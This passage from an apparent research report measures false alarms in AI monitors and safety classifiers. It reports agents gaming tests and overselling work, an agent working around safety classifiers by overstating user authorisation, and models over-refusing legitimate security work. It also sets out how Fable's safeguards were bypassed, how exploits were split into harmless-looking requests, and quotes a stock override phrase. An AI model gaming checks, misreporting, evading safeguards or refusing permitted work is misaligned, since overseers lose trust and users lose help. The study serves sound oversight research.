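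*Parallax* (2026) tested a guard that blocks an agent's actions one at a time, rather than monitoring its intent. At the strictest setting, the guard blocked 18 of 50 ordinary development actions. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injection caused 14 of those errors, labelling routine file writes, deletions, emails and web requests as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. Intent monitors that reuse classifiers trained for another purpose could make similar errors. At the default setting, which sent such actions to a second check, the guard blocked none of the 50, though with a sample that small the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

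### Monitors on real work

In March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its own staff's coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, which read each full conversation, including the agent's reasoning. The monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and people reviewed the more serious alerts within 30 minutes. Across tens of millions of trajectories, the monitor had raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke or imitate bad behaviour.

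That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories. Since nearly all the traffic was presumably benign, the false positive rate for moderate alerts can't be much higher than 0.01%, even if every alert was wrong. This is far lower than in any of the tests above, and it's the best evidence that a monitor can run on a large volume of ordinary coding without producing more alerts than its reviewers can handle.

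The figure doesn't measure the monitor's accuracy. It covers only alerts that reached moderate severity, so a test suite that set off a mild alert wouldn't appear in it. Alerts from red-teaming are arguably correct, so they shouldn't count as false alarms. The monitor's recall is unknown because OpenAI had found no real sabotage or scheming to test it on. OpenAI reported that the monitor caught everything employees had noticed and reported themselves, but this doesn't show that it would catch sabotage subtle enough for employees to miss.

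Some alerts are also hard to label true or false because they correctly flag the behaviour but people disagree about the intent behind it. In one case, an automated process sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time. The agent eventually began to answer with commands, including one to delete the folder that holds a user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. A reader of the transcript disagreed, arguing that the model seemed to be trying to make the messages stop.

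An OpenAI researcher later added that the company runs several monitors on every trajectory, including older models, partly in case the newest model would cover for itself. This could improve recall, but if any one monitor can raise an alert, each honest session also has more chances to trigger a false alarm.

In Transluce's study of 8,600 coding sessions, the researchers tried hard to avoid false alarms in the severe cases. They checked their language-model judges in several steps:

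1. Claude Fable expanded a short description of each behaviour into a detailed rubric, which the researchers reviewed and rewrote where necessary.
2. They ran the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read cases that the judge had called severe, and compared the verdicts with a small set they had labelled by hand.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as a sceptic. For each severe case it wrote the best argument that nothing bad had happened, and then decided whether the original verdict should stand.
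4. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

The 1.9% figure given earlier for severe evasion of checks came from the final judge, Claude Opus 5. The judge also found severe overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it was, in 1.8% of the public sessions. Transluce didn't report how often it agreed with the people, so the judge's false positive rate can't be calculated. At most, about 1.9% of sessions were wrongly flagged for severe evasion, since that is the share the judge flagged.

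The ceiling doesn't apply equally to all sessions, because many contain no review or test for an agent to evade, and the judge could hardly flag those. The risk of a false alarm is higher in sessions with explicit review rules, which may be why so many of the severe evasion cases came from one user, whose sessions had such rules. The rubric does address ordinary test maintenance. It counts adding a missing field to a test's sample data as a repair, but deleting the failed assertion as gaming the test.

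Human reviewers did check the results of another 2026 analysis, which searched 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes where the agent departed from what the developer wanted. A second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. The reviewers judged 93% of these to be correct, so about 1,100 were probably wrong. That 93% is a precision, which is only weakly connected to the false positive rate, as the invented example of 10 sabotaged sessions in a million showed. Most of the episodes were also failures to do as asked, which are much more common than disloyalty and usually easier to confirm.

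### Why the rates can't be averaged

These figures can't be combined into a typical false positive rate because they count different things and because different people or models decided what was honest.

| Evidence | Unit | Who decided what was honest | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | whole run | contractors and staff | 5%, chosen in advance |
| Matched honest runs | whole run | the set-up, then a language model | 2.4% to 31.5% |
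| Gabor and colleagues | final solution | people, for flagged solutions only | 3 of 308 for GPT-5 |
| *Parallax* | single action | the testers, who supplied the actions | 0% or 36% |
| OpenAI | whole trajectory | nobody, for most of the traffic | about 0.01% at most, moderate alerts only |
| Transluce | whole session | a language model, with spot checks by people | 1.9%, all severe evasion verdicts |

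A false alarm rate can be much higher when counted per session than per action. *SWE-chat*, the public dataset behind Transluce's 1.9%, contains 6,000 sessions from open-source developers and 355,000 tool calls by their agents, or about 59 per session. Suppose a guard wrongly blocks 6% of actions, which is still compatible with the result of none in 50. If its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 97% of honest sessions of that length.

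As the earlier examples showed, rates also depend on the mix of work. If a share *q* of a company's honest sessions involves testing, its overall rate is

$$\text{FPR} = q\,\text{FPR}_{\text{testing}} + (1-q)\,\text{FPR}_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose a monitor flags 12% of honest testing sessions (an invented figure, because nobody has published the real one) and 2.4% of other honest sessions. At a company where 23% of sessions involve tests, it would flag 4.6% of honest sessions overall. On a team where 80% involve tests, it would flag about 10%.

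## How often do monitors raise false alarms on legitimate security work?

Penetration testers break into systems with the owners' permission to find weak points, so they routinely write about exploits and payloads. No published study seems to measure how often intent monitors flag agents doing this work honestly. Nearly all the evidence concerns misuse classifiers or models trained to refuse dangerous requests.

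Misuse classifiers and intent monitors process the same words, but misuse is harder to judge here than the agent's intent. If someone asks an agent to write an exploit for the invented shop's login page, it's easy to check that the agent did as it was told, but the request may not show whether the user owns the shop. Legitimate security work could therefore set off far more false alarms in misuse classifiers than in a good intent monitor.

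Misuse safeguards and intent monitors are more likely to share a cause of false alarms than a false-alarm rate, because they can share components. SC Media reported that the misuse safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first screen the model's internal activations and then use a second classifier. If a check on activations reacts to "exploit" regardless of context, an intent monitor built the same way might too.

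### Trigger words in harmless instructions

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested small models given extra training to resist prompt injection attacks, which often contain phrases like "ignore previous instructions". The test included 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation that used words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass", about half of them in a security context.

The models used two defences, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ uses special markers to teach a model to separate instructions from other text. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of replies, one safe and one that follows the attacker's instructions.

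| Model and defence | General documentation refused | Security documentation refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 21 of 30 (70%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 1 of 30 (3%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 2 of 30 (7%) | 20 of 31 (65%) |

The StruQ model refused a text on how to ignore whitespace when comparing two versions of a file, a common setting that hides spacing changes so that a reviewer can focus on the real edits. The model also refused instructions to override a default timeout, which only change how long a program waits before giving up.

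SecAlign allowed the timeout instructions but refused guidance on how to "bypass certificate validation in development environments". A certificate proves a server's identity, and a developer's own test server often doesn't have a valid one, so skipping the check there is routine. Skipping it in a live system would be dangerous, much like the shop's `bypass_auth` option.

SecAlign therefore seems to react to a trigger word combined with a security topic. A developer who tested it only on whitespace and timeouts would conclude that trigger words caused almost no false alarms.

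Li and Zhao chose the samples as a stress test, looking for texts that the original models handled and the defended ones refused, so the 70% isn't a typical false alarm rate. That selection may also have affected the gap between general and security texts. They didn't replace the trigger words with neutral ones, so the evidence that individual words caused the refusals is indirect.

SecAlign had also damaged the models more generally. The Llama version refused to use its tools at the first step in 47% of 97 everyday tasks, such as finding a quarterly report in a folder. Meta's version of SecAlign, on a newer Llama, did much better. Li and Zhao give its false refusal rate as 0.2%, but that figure must come from a different set of samples, because one refusal in 61 samples would be 1.6%.

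### Refusals of defenders' requests

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 of the students' conversations with chatbots. The students made their requests while under attack, so this evidence is more realistic than that from CyberSecEval 2, an earlier benchmark that measured false refusals on synthetic challenges.

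The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. All three date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Refusals were most common for system hardening, which means closing off ways into a system, at 43.8%, and for malware analysis, at 34.3%. The models never refused to help with log analysis.

Campbell and colleagues compared prompts with and without 11 attack words, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass". They also looked for signs that the user had permission, such as the phrase "blue team", the usual name for the defenders.

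| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| With an attack word | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
| With a sign of permission | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |

Attack words nearly tripled the refusal rate, but they can't explain most of the refusals. The published percentages imply that only about 118 prompts contained any of the listed words, and that the models refused 36 of those. The other 255 refusals, 88% of the total, were for prompts that contained none of them.

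The researchers' attempts to predict refusals support the same conclusion. A classifier given only the attack words and signs of permission had an AUC of 0.572, barely better than guessing. One that used embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text's meaning, reached 0.827. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models reacted to how similar a prompt's meaning was to that of harmful requests, rather than to a list of keywords. A renaming test could miss this effect, because a request to analyse malware is still about malware after every alarming word is replaced.

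Claiming permission seems to have made refusals more likely. When the researchers reworded those prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Attackers often pretend to be security researchers, so the models may have learned to treat "authorised" as a warning sign, even when a defender uses it truthfully.

In the paper, models refused 50% of the prompts that contained both an attack word and a claim of permission, but the reported percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

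Ordinary wording can also inflate the count of refusals. Campbell and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list of typical refusal phrases. One was "potentially malicious", which a chatbot could easily use in a helpful answer about a suspicious file. In a check on 200 replies, the search labelled 50% as refusals, but human readers labelled only 35%. The error could be largest for malware analysis, where that phrase is most natural.

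### Safe code that looks dangerous

The Deception Benchmark, introduced in Amazon Web Services' *The state of AI for security*, tests whether language models can tell vulnerable code from code that only looks vulnerable. It doesn't test misuse classifiers or intent monitors, since it doesn't involve judging anyone's purpose. It still matters for monitoring because planting a security flaw is an obvious form of sabotage, and a monitor that mistakes safe code for vulnerable code could flag an honest agent as a saboteur.

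In a typical safe example, a web page uses text from a visitor to search a database. The page looks vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into the search box, but the code prevents this by passing the text to the database separately from the command.

Other examples keep the code the same and change its surroundings. For instance, the code may be able to send requests to internal servers, but a network rule in another file blocks them. The model has to read both the code and the rule to answer correctly.

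AWS tested 12 models on 9,695 scored samples, about half of them safe. It used two prompts, one requesting a direct verdict and one using what AWS calls proof-of-exploit prompting. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Safe code flagged, direct | Flaws missed, direct | Safe code flagged, proof of exploit | Flaws missed, proof of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |
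| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |

With the direct prompt, most of the models labeled nearly everything vulnerable. With the second prompt, all 12 raised fewer false alarms but missed between 7% and 44% of the real flaws. No combination of model and prompt kept both the false alarm rate and the miss rate below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for practical use.

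These rates are much higher than a monitor would have on ordinary code. AWS generated code samples, tested them on leading models, made them harder, and discarded any that the models classified easily. The models also had only one attempt and no tools to run the code. A human review of 100 scored samples found no wrong labels, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain the errors. The benchmark shows that current models can recognise a dangerous pattern and overlook the detail that makes it safe, but not how often this happens in everyday work.

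### The safeguards on Claude Fable

The most detailed public account of false alarms on security work concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Fable is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, but it has extra classifiers meant to detect dangerous security requests. When they block a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

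Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many of the false alarms were deliberate. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The score threshold for blocking is therefore low, and a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

A companion post by Anthropic sorts security work into four tiers.

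| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, writing malware, evading antivirus software | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, developing exploits | block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
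| Benign | debugging, secure coding, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | allow |

The tiers show how much a false alarm rate depends on the definition of a false alarm. If Fable refuses to help a penetration tester who has a signed contract, the tester would call the refusal a false alarm, but Anthropic wouldn't, because it meant to block that kind of request. The company accepts that only context separates the tester from a criminal, and it offers vetted defenders a model with fewer restrictions.

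On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

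Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, and it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests "during routine coding and debugging tasks". Anthropic places debugging in the benign tier, so these were false alarms even by its own definition. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

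Secrecy can also affect the number of false alarms. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on requests about developing advanced language models. After an outcry, Anthropic made the limits visible and apologised. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted, the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Developers of intent monitors could face the same choice if the agents they watch can learn how the monitor works.

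### Did the safeguards react to keywords?

Some early users suspected that Fable's classifiers were detecting the subject of security instead of bad intentions. longform.social described one tester whose requests went to Opus 4.8, and suggested that the classifiers might be picking out security requests in general. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists users' bug reports, including one about a refusal to edit the résumé of an "Application Security Architect". Such a résumé is full of security terms but harmless, so a reaction to vocabulary or topic is a natural explanation for the refusal.

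In another report, a user said that Fable refused a session in which the only input was "hello!", with no files open. The user's vocabulary doesn't explain that refusal. Bug reports also can't provide a false alarm rate, because nobody reports a request that goes through.

An unsigned experiment, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on the same 120 multiple-choice exam questions. Opus answered all of them, while Fable's classifiers blocked 43. They blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but none of the 15 on computer security.

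None of the 15 questions was blocked, which is weak evidence against the simplest version of the keyword theory, in which any security term would set off the classifiers. The true block rate on such questions could still be as high as 18%. The questions also asked for a single letter as the answer, and a classifier might allow exam questions but block requests to write code that contain the same terms.

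### Sessions flagged and sessions flagged wrongly

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct flags and false alarms. The Executive Brief's headline misreports it as the share of sessions in which the model blocks a greeting, which is probably far smaller.

As with OpenAI's alerts on its own coding agents, the share of sessions flagged roughly limits the overall false positive rate, but not the rate for any one group of users. If 4% of sessions involved security work, the safeguards could interrupt all of them and Anthropic's figure could still be correct.

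The same distinction matters for the improvements in Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives from the security safeguards in one passage, and about 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users in another. These may not be equivalent, because Anthropic also changed its policy to allow Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which earlier safeguards often blocked.

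Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times: 40 times on requests to find flaws, 50 on other harmless requests and 10 on dangerous ones. The new safeguards intervene 40 times: none on requests to find flaws, 30 on other harmless requests and the same 10 on dangerous ones.

- Interventions have fallen by 60%.
- If blocking a search for flaws never counted as an error, false alarms have fallen from 50 to 30, or by 40%.
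- If it always counted as an error, they have fallen from 90 to 30, or by 67%.

Users would welcome all of these changes equally, but only the drop from 50 to 30 shows that the classifier is better at recognising harmless work. The rest comes from allowing work that was prohibited before.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) provides some evidence of that kind of improvement. The company sampled security-related sessions from two earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5. In a separate test, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples, so the reduction in false alarms doesn't seem to have come from letting obvious attacks through. However, as in the tests of intent monitors on ordinary coding, a language model decided which sessions were honest.

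Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the newer Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable is better at attacking systems. False alarms could therefore rise again with each more capable model, even if the classifiers keep improving. OpenAI has a similar reason for caution because its GPT-6 Astra model has crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to AWS.

### How strict should the safeguards be?

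A simple calculation explains why a company might choose to block requests that are probably harmless. Let *q* be the probability that a particular request is dangerous, *H* the harm that a block would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of blocking it if it isn't. Blocking is worthwhile when

$$q\,H > (1-q)\,C \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, the company should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. At that threshold, the vast majority of blocked requests could be harmless. Anthropic's argument has the same form, though it doesn't publish a formula like this. The safeguards let Anthropic release the rest of the model's abilities widely, so it accepted that false alarms would frustrate users.

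Defenders dispute the values of both *H* and *C*. Cisco Talos, a security research group, argues that attackers don't need to defeat the safeguards on American models because they can use a model that doesn't refuse, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. If so, *H* is small because the block prevents little harm. Refusals also slow down a team responding to an attack, which raises *C*. Campbell and colleagues point out that refusals hinder an agent working alone more than a person, because the agent can't easily rephrase the request or do the job by hand.

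Anthropic partly accepts the argument about *H*. Its policy is to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to be more lenient about the rest. But the classifier it added in June blocked a technique even though Anthropic said weaker models could match the results. The case for that classifier depended more on resolving the dispute with the government than on preventing harm, and people doing routine coding were among those it inconvenienced.

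Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

The strongest argument for a wide margin comes from tests of Fable 5.1 by the security firm Trajectory Labs. Over about 74 hours, its testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. In ten attempts, they split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as a fix and a test to check it. Four of these attempts eventually produced an exploit with help from a weaker model. A classifier that judges one request at a time would have to block ordinary fixes and tests to stop this.

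Researchers disagree about what a classifier should examine instead. Campbell and colleagues want safeguards to infer the user's intent from a longer stretch of conversation. Irregular, a security company, argues in *Same Request, Different Outcome* that stated intent is unreliable because attackers can lie about it. It found that three leading models treated two requests for identical actions differently. Its accompanying paper, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), proposes weighing what a request would contribute to an attack, how risky and technically complex it is, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it.

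Irregular's approach suits a misuse classifier, which usually has no evidence of who the user is beyond what the user claims. It would be less suitable for an intent monitor, because an agent that writes an exploit is following instructions if the user asked for it, but committing a serious breach if the user didn't. The record of the task often shows which happened, while the code alone doesn't.

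False alarms from a misuse classifier can also lead to correct alerts from an intent monitor. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related problems occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. If a classifier wrongly blocks a harmless debugging request and the agent finds a way past the block, an intent monitor's alert about the bypass is still correct.

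## Can new thresholds or new training data remove the false alarms?

A developer whose monitor keeps flagging honest test suites can move the threshold, retrain the monitor, or do both. Moving the threshold takes little effort, but it doesn't change which sessions score higher than others. Retraining can change that ranking, though the improvement may not extend beyond the kind of examples the developer added.

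### Two meanings of calibration

Engineers use "calibration" for two operations. One converts a monitor's scores into probabilities, so that about 80% of the sessions scored at 0.8 are actually bad. Developers usually do this by fitting a rising curve that maps raw scores to the rates of bad sessions in labelled data.

Because the curve only rises, the sessions stay in the same order and the AUC doesn't change. If the honest test file scored higher than the sabotaged shop before, it still does afterwards. The benefit is that a reviewer can read the score as a probability.

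The probability of sabotage that a monitor's score implies depends on how common sabotage is. If a developer calibrates a monitor on equal numbers of honest and sabotaged sessions, a score of 0.8 means the odds of sabotage are 4 to 1. The odds started even, so the evidence has multiplied them by four. If only 10 sessions in a million are sabotaged, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.004%.

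A score can also be right on average but wrong for sessions that involve testing. If 1,000 sessions score 0.3 and 300 of them are bad, the score is right on average. But if 500 of those sessions involve testing and only 10 of them are bad, the true rate is 2% for testing sessions and 58% for the rest.

The other operation called calibration sets a threshold to fit a false alarm budget. The developer scores honest sessions and sets the threshold so that, for example, only 1% of them exceed it. This needs no examples of sabotage but many honest sessions. With only 300, the three highest scores determine the threshold, and a different sample could move it considerably.

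Sometimes no useful threshold keeps false positives within the allowed rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried GPT-6.1 Sol as a monitor of agents doing system administration, and gave any request that its provider blocked the maximum score of 100. Between 4.6% and 11.9% of harmless steps scored 100, depending on the agent. The monitor could meet a 1% limit on false positives only by never raising an alarm.

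### One threshold or two?

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 honest files, 2,000 of them tests and 8,000 production code (code that runs in the live product). It also scores 100 sabotaged test files and 100 sabotaged production files. The table shows how many files of each kind it would flag at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Honest tests | Honest production | Sabotaged tests | Sabotaged production |
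|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 240 (12%) | 80 (1%) | 90 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 92 (4.6%) | 8 (0.1%) | 70 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 20 (1%) | 0 | 40 | 50 |

The reviewers have time for 100 false alarms, which is 1% of the honest files. A single threshold of 0.7 for all code produces exactly that many. At that threshold, the monitor catches 145 of the 200 sabotaged files, but 92 of the false alarms come from tests, which make up a fifth of the honest files.

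The developer could instead hold each group to a false positive rate of 1%, using a threshold of 0.9 for tests and 0.5 for production. There are still 100 false alarms, but people who write tests no longer get most of them. Recall is now 40% for tests and 90% for production, and the monitor catches only 130 sabotaged files. Raising the threshold for tests removed 72 false alarms and lost 30 catches, while lowering it for production added 72 false alarms and gained only 15 catches.

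Separate thresholds would help if most sabotage were in production code. If 180 of the 200 sabotaged files were there, separate thresholds would catch 170 files, compared with 149 for the single threshold. But an agent that knew about the thresholds could put its sabotage in the tests, and exempting test files would make that even easier.

A threshold of 0.5 for all files would give a recall of 90% for both test files and production files, but the false positive rate would be 12% for test files and 1% for production files. By adjusting the thresholds, the developer can equalise either recall or the false positive rate. Equalising both would require a monitor that separates honest tests from sabotaged ones as well as it does production files.

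Real detectors can also have similar false positive rates in two fields but very different recall. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested prompt injection detectors on text from several fields. One detector, based on the small language model DistilBERT, flagged 1% of harmless finance prompts and 3% of harmless code prompts. It caught all the attacks written in the language of finance but only 44% of those in the language of code.

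### A threshold chosen without any code

A threshold chosen on one kind of traffic may give a different false positive rate on another. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested this with classifiers that detect cyberattack requests. The researchers set the thresholds using harmless prompts unrelated to coding, then measured false alarms on 33,132 short prompts about coding.

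They also tested hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble attacks, collected by security experts. Examples include a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw, a request to review code for vulnerabilities, and a query from someone learning on a security training site.

The probes differ mainly in how they combine token scores:

- A mean probe averages all tokens equally.
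- A moving-average probe keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, and takes its highest value.
- An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, then takes a weighted average.
- A MultiMax probe learns several ways of scoring a token, takes the highest score under each, and adds them up.
- A rolling attention probe takes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest.

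For the rolling probe, with $a_j$ for the weight of token *j* and $v_j$ for its score, the result is

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

The long prompts in the table are made of whole code repositories, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. The last row is for a language model that reads the prompt and gives a verdict.

| Classifier | Coding prompts flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
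|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 11% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Moving average | 1.0% | 17% | 14% | 11% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 10% | 0.0% | 10% | 88% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The researchers selected the rolling attention probe for further experiments. Its false-alarm rate of 0.7% on coding prompts is encouraging, because they set the threshold on other kinds of traffic and the test set is large. Ordinary coding prompts presumably include some requests for mocks and stubs, although the paper doesn't report how many.

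The same probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as coding prompts. It flagged an even higher share, 11%, of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, though judging by the percentages there were only 61 of these. Changing the pooling method greatly affected results on long prompts but had less effect on the hard negatives, where every classifier in the table had a false positive rate of at least 4.7%.

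This was partly deliberate. When setting thresholds and comparing classifiers, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic 10 times as heavily as missed attacks and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on hard negatives. They considered it acceptable to flag a security question occasionally.

The researchers also tried giving missed attacks a fifth of their original weight, which favours higher thresholds. The share of prompts that the rolling attention probe flagged then fell from 6.7% to 2.0% for hard negatives and from 0.7% to 0.2% for coding prompts. But the share of attacks it missed rose from 8.6% to 17% for short attacks, and from 42% to 70% for attacks that Gemini had hidden inside a narrative. The researchers trained 100 versions of each probe and kept the one that did best under the chosen weights, so these changes may come from a different version of the probe as well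 as a different threshold.

Rewriting the instructions for a language-model classifier had much the same effect. The researchers compared nine prompts, some of which they had edited to correct specific mistakes. Changing the prompt traded false alarms for missed attacks, and no prompt reduced both compared with the original.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses two thresholds, $t_1$ and $t_2$, and a second classifier. If a probe gives a prompt the score *s*, then

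$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } s \le t_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } t_1 < s < t_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge t_2 \end{cases}$$

In Google DeepMind's cascade, a probe handles the easy cases at almost no cost and passes only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap widely, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

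It isn't clear that the cascade reduced false alarms on security questions, because the researchers report only a single combined error for it. Flash on its own flagged 14% of the hard negatives, twice as many as the probe, so sending those prompts to Flash could have increased false alarms.

A cascade also can't correct the probe's high-confidence mistakes. Suppose the upper threshold is 0.9. If the shop's test file scores 0.6, the language model reads it and can recognize that it is a test. If the file scores 0.95, the alarm goes straight to a reviewer.

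### When the false alarms have the highest scores

Shire and Kim trained detectors that often made confident mistakes. Their stress test contained 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or instructions without trying to override anything. They wrote 600 of these and selected the other 872 by topic from public collections of conversations and instructions.

Their strongest detector, based on the language model DeBERTa, flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts in ordinary test data and had an F1 score of 0.988 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). On the stress test, it flagged 31% of the prompts from public collections and 48% of those the researchers wrote.

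In one training run, 63% of the stress-test prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more. A cascade with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore send only about 5% of the prompts to the language model and raise false alarms on 32%.

The researchers then tried every threshold from 0 to 1, looking for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher and flagged no more than 10% of the prompts from public collections. None of their three detectors had such a threshold in any training run. At thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false positive rates averaged 23% for DeBERTa, 28% for DistilBERT and 24% for a TF-IDF word count.

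Thresholds didn't carry over from one training run to the next either. The researchers trained DeBERTa five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A developer who retrains a monitor and keeps the old threshold could get a very different number of false alarms.

A list of suspicious words and patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data but flagged 23% of the harmless stress-test prompts. Shire and Kim suspect that their trained detectors also relied on surface features that attacks share with honest writing about security, though they didn't test this directly.

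### Adding harmless examples to the training data

A detector that has learned the wrong features can be retrained on harmless examples that contain them, called hard negatives. Shire and Kim added hard negatives to the training data of their DeBERTa and DistilBERT detectors. False alarms nearly disappeared on the stress-test prompts that the researchers had written, but most remained on the prompts from public collections, where the rate stayed far above the 10% target.

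Adding more examples of the same kind didn't close the gap. Most of the remaining problem came from prompts structured like an attack, for example as a series of instructions. The collection a prompt came from had a smaller effect. Training on harmless prompts from the public collections might work better, but the researchers didn't try it.

An intent monitor trained on a list of mock and stub examples may still raise false alarms on real code. For example, a developer might write 500 harmless snippets containing names like `FakePaymentGateway`, `stub_clock` and `MockEmailService`, each in a neat test file with a clear assertion. After training on 400 of them, the monitor raises no alarms on the other 100. But at a real company, one helper file might replace the network library for every test, and a fake from an abandoned project might sit in a folder called `misc`. The monitor may have learned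 what the developer's snippets look like instead of what makes a test double harmless.

A better approach would be to collect honest test code from many repositories, keep several whole repositories out of the training data, and report the false positive rate on those repositories separately.

A one-sided list can also make the monitor miss sabotage. If "mock" and "fake" appear only in harmless training examples, the monitor can learn to treat them as signs of honesty, and it would then give a lower score to the agent that connects the live shop to `FakePaymentGateway`. Each harmless example therefore needs a bad counterpart with the same words. Shire and Kim found no measurable drop in performance on ordinary test data after adding hard negatives, but that data might not reveal a drop limited to sabotage that uses a fake.

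### Training for a particular kind of deception

Probe developers can also change what counts as deception in the training data. The original deception probe was trained on contrastive pairs, in which the same factual statement follows either an honest or a deceptive instruction. Natarajan and colleagues kept this design but varied the instructions. They had a language model write 23 instruction pairs based on a published list of deception types. Sixteen covered deception such as concealment, forgery and lying under pressure, and seven covered behaviour that isn't deceptive. Another 34 pairs varied the wording without targeting any type.

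| Probe | Mean AUC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen from the results | 0.797 |

The biggest improvement came on a dataset of lies about known facts, where the standard probe had an AUC of 0.374 and one trained on dishonesty under pressure had 0.697. On a sandbagging dataset, instructions about concealment raised the AUC from 0.518 to 0.657. On a game where the model had to lie convincingly, the standard probe already had an AUC of 0.984, which left almost no room for improvement.

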